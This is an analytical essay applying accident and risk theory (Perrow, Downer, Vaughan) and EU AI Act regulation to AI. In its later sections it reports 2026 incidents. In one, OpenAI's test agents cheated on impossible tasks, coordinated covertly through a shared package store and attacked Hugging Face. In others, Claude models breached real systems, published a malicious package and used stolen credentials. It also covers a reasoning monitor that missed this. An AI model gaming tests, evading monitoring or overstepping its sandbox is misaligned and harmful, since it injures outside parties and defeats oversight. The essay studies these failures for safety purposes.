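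In the factual dimension, the problem is how to decide which systems are high-risk. Regulators traditionally asked scientists to estimate a hazard and politicians to decide whether it was worth accepting, although the two steps were never fully separate. The AI Act instead lists high-risk uses that the EU institutions negotiated. Kusche found every item plausible but found no rule that would generate the list. The Commission may add a use whose risk is "equivalent to or greater than" that of the existing ones, but the Act provides no method for comparing them. People therefore have to rely on their values to decide whether a system threatens those values. Standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, have to work out much of the detail.

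The social dimension concerns the gap between those who decide and those who are affected, which the drafters hoped to bridge with trust. People who choose to trust a system become decision-makers to some extent, because they accept the risk of being wrong. However, an employee whose manager uses AI to assess her work cannot avoid the assessment by distrusting the AI. Kusche also found the reasoning circular, because people are supposed to trust AI on the grounds that it respects their rights, but they need trust only because it might not respect them.

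*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that strengthens this last criticism. A health insurer uses a system to predict customers' future illnesses and raises some premiums as a result. Even though independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may have good reason to distrust it, because overestimating the risk of illness earns the insurer more. Certification can improve the system, but the insurer still decides how to use it.

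Kusche's three paradoxes are not equally serious. Fire regulations exist because buildings may burn, and that does not make them incoherent. Kusche concedes that the first paradox looks weaker when broad principles are separated from specific rules. The lack of a method for comparing risks is a bigger practical problem, because a company or citizen who disputes a classification has nothing to check it against. Kusche concludes that the Act is unlikely to create the conditions for trustworthy AI, but this was a prediction based on documents, made before anyone had enforced the law.

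### What "systemic risk" adds

The Commission's first draft dealt with particular uses of AI and did not consider general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the negotiators added rules for these models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act's examples of such risks include disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and harm to democratic processes. A model falls into this category because of its "high-impact capabilities", whatever use its developer intends.

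According to Kusche, the category of systemic risk mainly adds a concern with scale. A wave of false information before an election may do more harm than the sum of the violations of each voter's rights. The category also changes who must act. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants makes the decision that puts them at risk, but the systemic-risk rules place duties on the company that built the model, before anyone knows all its uses.

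Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that developers must test their models for weaknesses and possible misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment that runs them from cyberattack. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

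The systemic-risk duties already apply, but lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table gives the main dates from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
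| Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

People who have the least choice about AI, such as job applicants, must therefore wait longest for many of the Act's protections.

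The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. A request does not mean a company has broken the law.

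Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, Arab48 reports. But the EU has few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its new enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The attack came a few weeks before those powers took effect, so it does not show how well the reporting duty works now.

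### Who is right, and how large is the hazard?

Luhmann's theory explains why two sides disagree but not which of them is right. One group of residents may oppose a chemical plant that is poisoning their wells, and another a phone mast that does them no harm. In Luhmann's terms both groups face a danger, because both attribute a possible harm to somebody else's decision. A council that has to rule on the two complaints also needs evidence about whether the plant and the mast are harmful.

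The theory is equally unhelpful about the size of a hazard. An AI system that might delay a parcel and one that might help somebody start a pandemic can both be a risk to the developer and a danger to everyone else. The word "danger" also covers both rain and a neighbour's factory, although people can protest only against the factory. Luhmann handled this difference with a separate distinction between decision-makers and those affected, but he offered no comparable distinction for size.

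Luhmann's defenders can reply that he never meant to measure hazards. Klawitter's *Oekologische Kommunikation*, a review of Luhmann's 1986 book on the environment, points to a passage in which Luhmann denied trying to solve society's urgent environmental problems, or even to explain them. He wanted to explain how society communicates about them. He approached risk in the same way, so it is unfair to fault his theory for failing to measure hazards.

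The reply does not protect Luhmann's claim that better information cannot settle these conflicts, because that claim is about how people behave and evidence could count against it. Even with this reply, regulators still need other theories. Luhmann can help them see why Hugging Face might object to a test that OpenAI considered worth the risk, but they need to understand the test environment to judge how likely the agents were to get out.

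## Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow wanted to know why some systems fail even when the people running them are competent. He wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he extended his conclusions to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams. He argued that the most troubling accidents come from the way the parts of a system are connected, so better operators and equipment will not prevent all of them.

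### Complexity and coupling

A system is interactively complex if small failures in different parts can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another. If the heat exchanger between them fails, the failure disrupts both processes, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together. A large system can lack this kind of complexity. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

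A system is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between its parts that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in. Chemical processing is tightly coupled because a reaction proceeds at its own pace, and operators may be unable to pause it or change the order of the steps. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class, or the students can wait a week.

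In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow placed about two dozen systems on a chart of these two properties. The table gives examples from each corner.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

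When a dam fails, engineers can usually understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. Surprises are common in universities, but people have time to deal with them. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where operators face a failure they do not understand and have no time to work it out. He called the result a normal accident, or a system accident.

Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent, just as death is normal although each person dies only once. Accidents in which a single part breaks and the damage follows a path that engineers anticipated are far more common. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* reports his estimates that American nuclear plants reported roughly 3,000 events a year, that about a tenth of these were accidents, and that 5% to 10% of those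 accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, hardly any of which injured anyone.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. High-pressure water in the first loop carried heat from the radioactive core to the second loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine.

On 28 March 1979, about a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the second loop. The leak probably caused a false signal, which stopped the pumps in that loop. The turbine shut down, and heat began to build up in the reactor.

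Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but they were pumping against closed valves. Workers had shut the valves for maintenance two days earlier and not reopened them. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.

As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let some of it out, and control rods dropped into the core to stop the chain reaction. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

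The fourth failure was in the control room, where a light indicated that the valve had closed, although the light registered only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. Cooling water then escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. High-pressure pumps had come on to replace it, but the operators made matters worse by cutting them back because a tank called the pressurizer seemed to be filling up. Steam in that tank cushions the pipes against shocks, and the operators had been trained not to let water replace it. No instrument measured how much water was left around the core. According to figures in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the reactor was at one point losing more than 800 gallons a minute and gaining 50.

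More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Hydrogen exploded in the containment building about ten hours in, but the building held.

Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* claims that nobody could have prevented the accident. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures, but failures can do far more harm in combination. As Perrow put it, "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand".

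His own evidence casts doubt on that. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the high-pressure pumps. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, so the core survived. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers. Their memo passed from office to office, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after an engineer first drafted it.

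Perrow replied that the memo stood out only in hindsight, since the industry produced about 2,000 event reports a year. Some of the company's experts also thought the memo's advice was dangerous. They had a point, because operators at another plant later followed the new instructions and got into trouble, and the company moved back towards the old ones.

An article in the magazine of the American Nuclear Society lists several omissions in the plant's design and argues that correcting any one of them would have avoided the accident. This is compatible with the core of Perrow's theory, since correcting one omission prevents one accident but leaves countless other combinations of failures. But a timely letter might have prevented this accident, so it is hard to accept that nobody could have.

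### When safety devices cause accidents

A precaution can introduce a new way to fail. The misleading light was a safety device, and so was the piece of metal that damaged the Fermi reactor near Detroit. An advisory committee on safety had insisted on adding some zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. A piece tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow used this accident to illustrate the danger of added precautions, although he classed it as a component failure.

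Part of the reason is that the number of pairs of parts grows faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs. If engineers add five safety devices, it contains 5,460, so 5% more parts produce about 10% more pairs. The parts in most pairs will never affect each other, but nobody can test every pair, let alone every group of three or four.

Safety devices also spend most of their time idle. A valve that stops liquid from flowing backwards may sit open for years, and by the time somebody needs it, corrosion or debris may have jammed it.

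Perrow accepted that backup systems prevent many accidents, and he did not conclude that engineers should remove their safety devices. But each backup makes the system harder to understand, and he thought that at some point the added difficulty outweighs the protection.

### Who should be in charge?

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. In a tightly coupled system, a local mistake spreads quickly, so operators need to follow procedures that someone with a view of the whole system has worked out in advance. In a complex system, failures combine in ways that no procedure covers, so the people closest to the problem need the freedom to improvise. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators would have to follow procedures without question and also recognise when to depart from them.

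The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training on the pumps, and that damaged the core. In a different accident, ignoring the same training could have burst the pipes.

Perrow thought the only solution was to redesign such systems, which would make them considerably less efficient. He therefore sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by how costly the alternatives were. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerated but improved chemical plants and air traffic control. This ranking depends as much on the cost of the alternatives as on the theory of accidents, so an engineer who thinks coal is worse than nuclear power could accept all of Perrow's account of Three Mile Island and still reject his call to abandon nuclear power.

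### The aircraft carrier

A group of Berkeley researchers thought that some organisations had already solved Perrow's dilemma. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations aboard American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, sometimes at night while the ship pitches. They found that the crews were remarkably reliable even though nobody on or off the ship could know every task involved.

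An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy. The researchers expected constant formal orders and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked in practice. Rochlin and colleagues described how authority moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and how even a junior sailor could halt flight operations on seeing a danger. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia patient safety foundation, adds that carriers reorganise to suit the task, for instance when they switch from night training to a humanitarian mission.

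These studies and others of air traffic control became the basis of high reliability theory. Its supporters hold that organisations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if they put safety first, train constantly and learn from small errors. An organisation can also be centralised on an ordinary day and decentralised in an emergency, which Perrow had thought close to impossible. When the skies were busy, for example, air traffic controllers would gather round the colleague with the heaviest load and help watch for trouble.

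*Organizing for Reliability* points out in its opening chapter that the researchers studied parts of organisations that may not represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of an aircraft carrier's tasks. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed. Perrow explained the reliability of air traffic control differently, arguing that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling.

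The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. One of his cases occurred on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm give the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

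According to Perrow, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw made things worse. Sagan blamed this partly on groups within the military that protected their own interests, a factor Perrow thought he had underrated. Perrow was not a neutral source, since Sagan's findings favoured Perrow's own theory. A supporter of high reliability theory could also point out that the officer at Volk Field improvised successfully, much as a sailor on an aircraft carrier might have.

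### Could the theory be wrong?

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the perspective does not seem to be falsifiable. If a plant runs for forty years without a normal accident, a supporter can say that the accident is still to come. An analyst can also decide after the event where the system begins and ends. If the system is the plant at Three Mile Island, four failures combined in a way that baffled its operators, but if the system includes the manufacturer, the main failure may have been that nobody sent a memo.

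Perrow did not classify Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because he thought they all involved large, avoidable mistakes. Excluding them makes the theory harder to stretch to fit any accident, but also narrower, since it then does not explain the accidents that people most want to prevent. Hopkins makes this criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory*, and also argues that Perrow defined his concepts poorly and that the theory is of little use for policy. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, they argue, engineers and managers often behave as if it were false.

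Accidents can be inevitable in the long run and still be rare. Suppose 100 plants each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident across all the plants is 63%. If better organisation cuts each plant's annual chance to one in 100,000, the ten-year figure falls to 1%. Given unlimited time, an accident is inevitable in both cases, but the better-organised plants are much safer. Perrow can therefore be right that the risk never reaches zero even if his rivals are right that good organisation matters enormously. Perrow's theory would be easier to test if researchers scored systems for complexity and coupling before anything went wrong and then compared their accident rates.

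### From reactors to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI already met Perrow's conditions. Neural networks are opaque, and systems that trade shares or fight in cyberspace act too fast for a human to stop them. Maas added that a tripwire or an automatic shutdown can itself fail in unexpected ways, and may encourage people to trust the system too much. He thought people had a reasonable chance of catching an algorithm's mistakes where it only advises a slow-moving institution such as a court. He recommended slowing systems down, using varied designs and sharing incident reports, but called his remedies "largely speculative".

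Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI in a different quadrant of Perrow's chart. They judged it complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They assumed that this would change, and concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen. They also thought it important that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, unlike a reactor, and that the models usually work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They did not expect deadly accidents soon. To keep coupling loose, they suggested simple measures such as a screen that asks the user to confirm an action.

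Maas thus considered many AI systems tightly coupled, while Bianchi and colleagues, writing five years later, considered them loosely coupled. They had different systems in mind, but the disagreement supports Hopkins's complaint that the concepts are vague. Both papers also treat opacity as evidence of complexity in Perrow's sense. A single network that misreads an X-ray may be impossible to interpret, but only one part has failed and nothing has interacted with it. Both papers also cite disasters that Perrow excluded. Maas lists Challenger among the failures that the theory helps to explain, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined.

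Later writers have used the conclusion as a starting point. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites both papers for the view that severe incidents are inevitable over time. Neither paper showed this; in both, it was an inference from Perrow, whose own claim is difficult to test.

Newer research looks more closely at groups of agents. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent's mistake spreads when its output becomes another's input. If five agents in a row each introduce an undetected error in 2% of cases, almost 10% of the final results will contain one. In Perrow's terms, this is a linear failure, more like a railway accident than a reactor accident, because the error follows a predictable path.

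*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) considers less predictable interactions, in electricity grids and welfare systems, but its cases are imagined. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on groups of agents in businesses, cites more direct evidence from a study of fifteen risks that arise from such groups, including conformity and something like collusion. The problems appeared fairly often, and safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI system to explain which interactions they mean. Two sets of events in 2026 make such an explanation possible.

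### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable.

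OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store. Some of the tasks were also impossible because the flaws involved could not produce the required results, which the test's designers had not realised.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the shared store, and on 8 July one of them turned part of the store into a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually used it, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

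The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. According to METR, OpenAI had not built that check. Perrow warned that adding a safety device can cause an accident, and in this case hundreds of agents took extreme measures partly to evade a safety device that did not exist.

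The theory explains much of this. An impossible task would normally produce a failed run, and a shared store would normally deliver packages. Together they gave agents a reason to cheat and a way to find one another, which OpenAI had evidently not planned for. The store connected parts that were supposed to be separate, a typical source of complexity in Perrow's sense. The agents' false belief about the scorer also resembles the operators' mistaken understanding of the reactor.

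Tight coupling fits less well. Three Mile Island went wrong in thirteen seconds, while the agents spent days organising their attack. An engineer who had noticed the message board on 9 July would have had time to shut it down. Calling the system tightly coupled because the agents sent tens of thousands of messages in five days, too many for people to understand in time, would make the term mean that nobody was watching closely enough. Almost any accident that people failed to stop would then qualify. Silvast and Kelman's objection has some force here.

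### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In each run, a single model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

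These were probably component failures by Perrow's definitions. One part of the set-up was wrong, and Anthropic believes nothing would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The fault affected several exercises, much as one fire can disable three safety valves, but there was no baffling combination of failures.

At first Anthropic also saw the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's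 database.

To find out what caused this behaviour, Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without what came before them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

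A newcomer also saved the core at Three Mile Island. But the people already in the room can mislead a newcomer, and one of Anthropic's monitors had a similar weakness. It read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, treated the environment as simulated, and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A second monitor that judges the actions without seeing the reasoning might help.

Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation and tried different models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This difference suggests that accidents depend on a system's components as well as its structure, and that a better component can prevent many accidents even when the structure around it is faulty. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

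Maas predicted that near misses would be hard to recognise in opaque systems, and he was largely right. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August. There have been many warnings in 2026, although Maas thought there might be few before a serious failure. Companies sometimes needed months or an outsider to notice them.

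### When the parts have goals

In the accidents Perrow described, such as Three Mile Island, failures combine by chance, but an AI agent trying to finish a task may search for the combination of weaknesses that lets it through. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and if they can communicate, that agent can share its method with the rest. A risk estimate based on a single agent would therefore be far too low.

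Agents can also change the structure of the system. Perrow advised designers to loosen the coupling between parts, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents separate, but the agents built connections between themselves. A system's place on Perrow's chart may therefore change within a week. Researchers have studied cascades in power grids and financial markets. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that agents may adapt as a cascade develops, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and control.

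An essay on AIhub objects to explanations of this kind. It argues that when a system appears to decide something, people have always chosen its objectives, training and permissions, and that talk of autonomy hides those choices. This is a fair point about responsibility, since OpenAI set the tasks and ran the shared store. But an engineer can hold OpenAI responsible and still need to know what the agents were trying to do, because this helps predict where the agents will look next.

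The cause of their behaviour also matters more than Perrow's theory would suggest. Perrow considered the trigger of a normal accident relatively unimportant, because another would have come along. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its origins, including any training that had rewarded it. If training has taught a model to cheat when a task is impossible, repairing the shared store will not remove that tendency.

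High reliability theory has a different problem. Decentralised authority works only if the people or agents who receive it share the organisation's concern for safety. A carrier can let its most junior sailors stop a landing because they want the plane to land safely. OpenAI's agents were also closest to the trouble and understood parts of it better than anyone else, and some recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, but they joined in anyway. Carriers also depend on long practice with fairly stable technology, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

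Systems safety engineers offer a more practical approach. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains, they identify the states that come before an accident, then redesign the system to rule those states out or add controls that bring it back to normal. They do not need to foresee every sequence of failures that might lead to those states. In both sets of incidents, the dangerous state was that an agent under test could reach other people's computers. Anthropic's partner could have found this with a simple connection test before each exercise. OpenAI would have had to keep testing during the runs, because its agents were looking for a way out.

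## Why tests and organisations miss dangers

A connection test catches a fault that engineers know to look for. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) used the term "epistemic accidents" for failures caused by faults that engineers had good reason not to look for. In these accidents, a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false, and people learn this only when something breaks.

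### The roof of Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 took off from Hilo in Hawaii, climbed to 24,000 feet and lost an eighteen-foot length of its roof, leaving first-class passengers strapped into seats in the open air. The wind carried away a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, but the pilots landed safely and everyone else survived.

Boeing knew that pressurising and depressurising the cabin on every flight weakens an aircraft's metal skin. To see how long the skin would last, its engineers put half a fuselage section through 150,000 of these cycles, twice the number of flights they planned for. No major cracks appeared. As a second defence, metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. The straps were designed to turn a tear aside so that it opened a small flap and released the air harmlessly. When the engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised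 section to imitate a broken engine, the skin flapped open as they had predicted. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches.

Aloha's aircraft failed after about 90,000 flights. It was nineteen years old, it flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between the layers of its skin had bonded badly. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could reach 40 inches between inspections. They had not expected a row of them to join suddenly into a tear too long for the straps to stop. The laboratory fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, so more test cycles would probably not have revealed the problem.

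In Perrow's terms, this was a component failure, which careful people should be able to prevent. Downer disagrees that care would have been enough, because the engineers' tests relied on the same beliefs about metal fatigue as their design.

Epistemic accidents are also more likely to happen again. The exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never recur, but another old 737 would probably have lost its roof if investigators had not worked out why the first one did. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up and fell into the sea because stress had cracked the metal around the corners of its windows. Investigators did not discover this until after a second Comet crashed from the same cause in April.

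The Aloha accident may have been preventable. Boeing had warned airlines about the poor bonding years earlier. The official investigation blamed Aloha's maintenance, although the airline protested that it had followed the rules. One passenger recalled seeing a crack near the door as she boarded. Downer thinks such signs look like warnings only in hindsight, because everybody believed that people would notice a crack long before it became dangerous. His argument is persuasive about the engineers who designed the straps, but less so about a crack that a passenger could see.

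### Three billion hours

American regulators expect each safety-critical system in an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours on average. If failures occur at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free test long enough that a machine with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is therefore about three billion hours, which would take one machine about 342,000 years.

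Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, puts a billion hours at more than 114,000 years. A machine that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so such a run would be weak evidence that a machine's failure rate is any lower. Testing 1,000 machines side by side would shorten the full test of three billion hours to 342 years. If one of them failed, the engineers would need 4.7 billion hours in total.

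Engineers therefore test components for much shorter times and combine the results, assuming that backups fail independently. For example, regulators check that an engine can survive a bird strike by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, though specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed. Even a perfect test of one engine would not show how often both engines fail together, because birds fly in flocks and can hit both at once.

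A test differs from the world in countless ways, and testers must judge which differences matter, using theories that may be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the example of a soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. The American regulator's initial tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil, wheat growing in it died within two weeks. Scientists disputed how close regulators had come to approving field trials and how far the bacterium would have spread, but no number of tests in sterile soil would have revealed how it interacted with other microbes.

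### Why jetliners are reliable anyway

Airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators calculated, although by this reasoning nobody should be able to certify a reliable airliner. Downer explains this by arguing that regulators really depend on the record of older airliners rather than on the tests. Thousands of these have flown for years, often for more than twenty hours a day, and a new airliner closely resembles them, so regulators can look at how often the older ones failed and check that the changes are small.

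Airliner manufacturers deliberately keep the changes from one design to the next small. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Investigators also work hard to explain each crash, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. Their findings stay useful because the next aircraft will be much like the last.

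Concorde lacked this inheritance because its speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and an unusual cruising height. It had one fatal crash in twenty-seven years, but only fourteen aircraft entered service and they made about 50,000 flights. By Downer's count, 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and the years without a fatal crash before it did not show that the design was safe.

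Reactors have even less operating experience. If all of the roughly 400 reactors in the world in 2011 had run for sixty years without an accident, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours, a fourteenth of the required total. Reactors also differ by type, generation and site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts elsewhere said that those reactors were unlike their own. Downer points out that if another country's meltdown is irrelevant to a plant's safety, that country's years without a meltdown are irrelevant too.

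A defender of nuclear power could reply that a containment building can keep a reactor failure from hurting many people, as it did at Three Mile Island. Downer would welcome attention to consequences, since he complains that American regulators largely stopped studying the effects of the worst accidents after the 1975 Reactor Safety Study found such accidents extremely improbable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024) he extends his doubts to deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence, which also lack aviation's long record.

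### The letter about the coal tip

The British sociologist Barry Turner started with disasters that people had been warned about. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger of tipping slurry behind the school, and the heap had already slipped once. The Board had rules for safety underground but no policy on the stability of its waste heaps.

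Turner called such disasters failures of foresight, and the years in which the warnings accumulate an incubation period. People misread the warnings because they share a mistaken idea of where danger lies, or because they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Sometimes each organisation holds only part of the information. Downer notes that Turner saw how heeding the warnings could be very hard in practice. Investigators know which heap slid, so they can pick out the letter about it, whereas an official at the time might have had many letters about heaps that never moved. This difficulty is less of an excuse at Aberfan, because the heap stood above a school.

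### How deviance becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan asked why an organisation might keep tolerating a warning sign after its own experts had studied it. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and she rejected the popular story that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The designers expected the rings to stay undamaged, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.

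Vaughan traced a sequence that repeated for years. The engineers officially acknowledged a sign of danger, analysed the damage and ran tests. Based on the results, they formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, their decision seemed right. The next time they found erosion, they compared it with the amount they had already accepted instead of the original expectation of none.

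There were reasons for each decision. In one test, a ring still sealed after engineers had cut away more rubber than the gas had ever eroded, and every joint had a backup ring. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, objected that a ring designed not to erode has no safety margin once it erodes, and that the damage meant the engineers did not understand the joint.

In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch yet, engineers found that gas had blown past a rubber ring sealing a booster joint. Some of them suspected that cold stiffened the rubber. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, one of them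 told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers had data that might have persuaded NASA, but they compared only the flights on which rings were damaged. The inquiry later looked at every flight and found heat damage to rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

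The burden of proof had also shifted. NASA normally expected its contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Beck would have seen this as a question of who must supply the proof.

Downer reads Vaughan's evidence differently. He argues that a complicated machine always departs from its predicted behaviour somewhere, so engineers cannot tell in advance which departure will be fatal. *Unsafe at any AUC*, the 2026 paper on AI and systems safety, takes nearly the opposite view, and argues that in disasters such as Challenger the hazards were well known but organisations failed to act on them. Downer's reading fits 1981, when a little erosion could have meant many things, but the paper's view fits the night before the launch much better, because by then the engineers had named the part and the weather that worried them.

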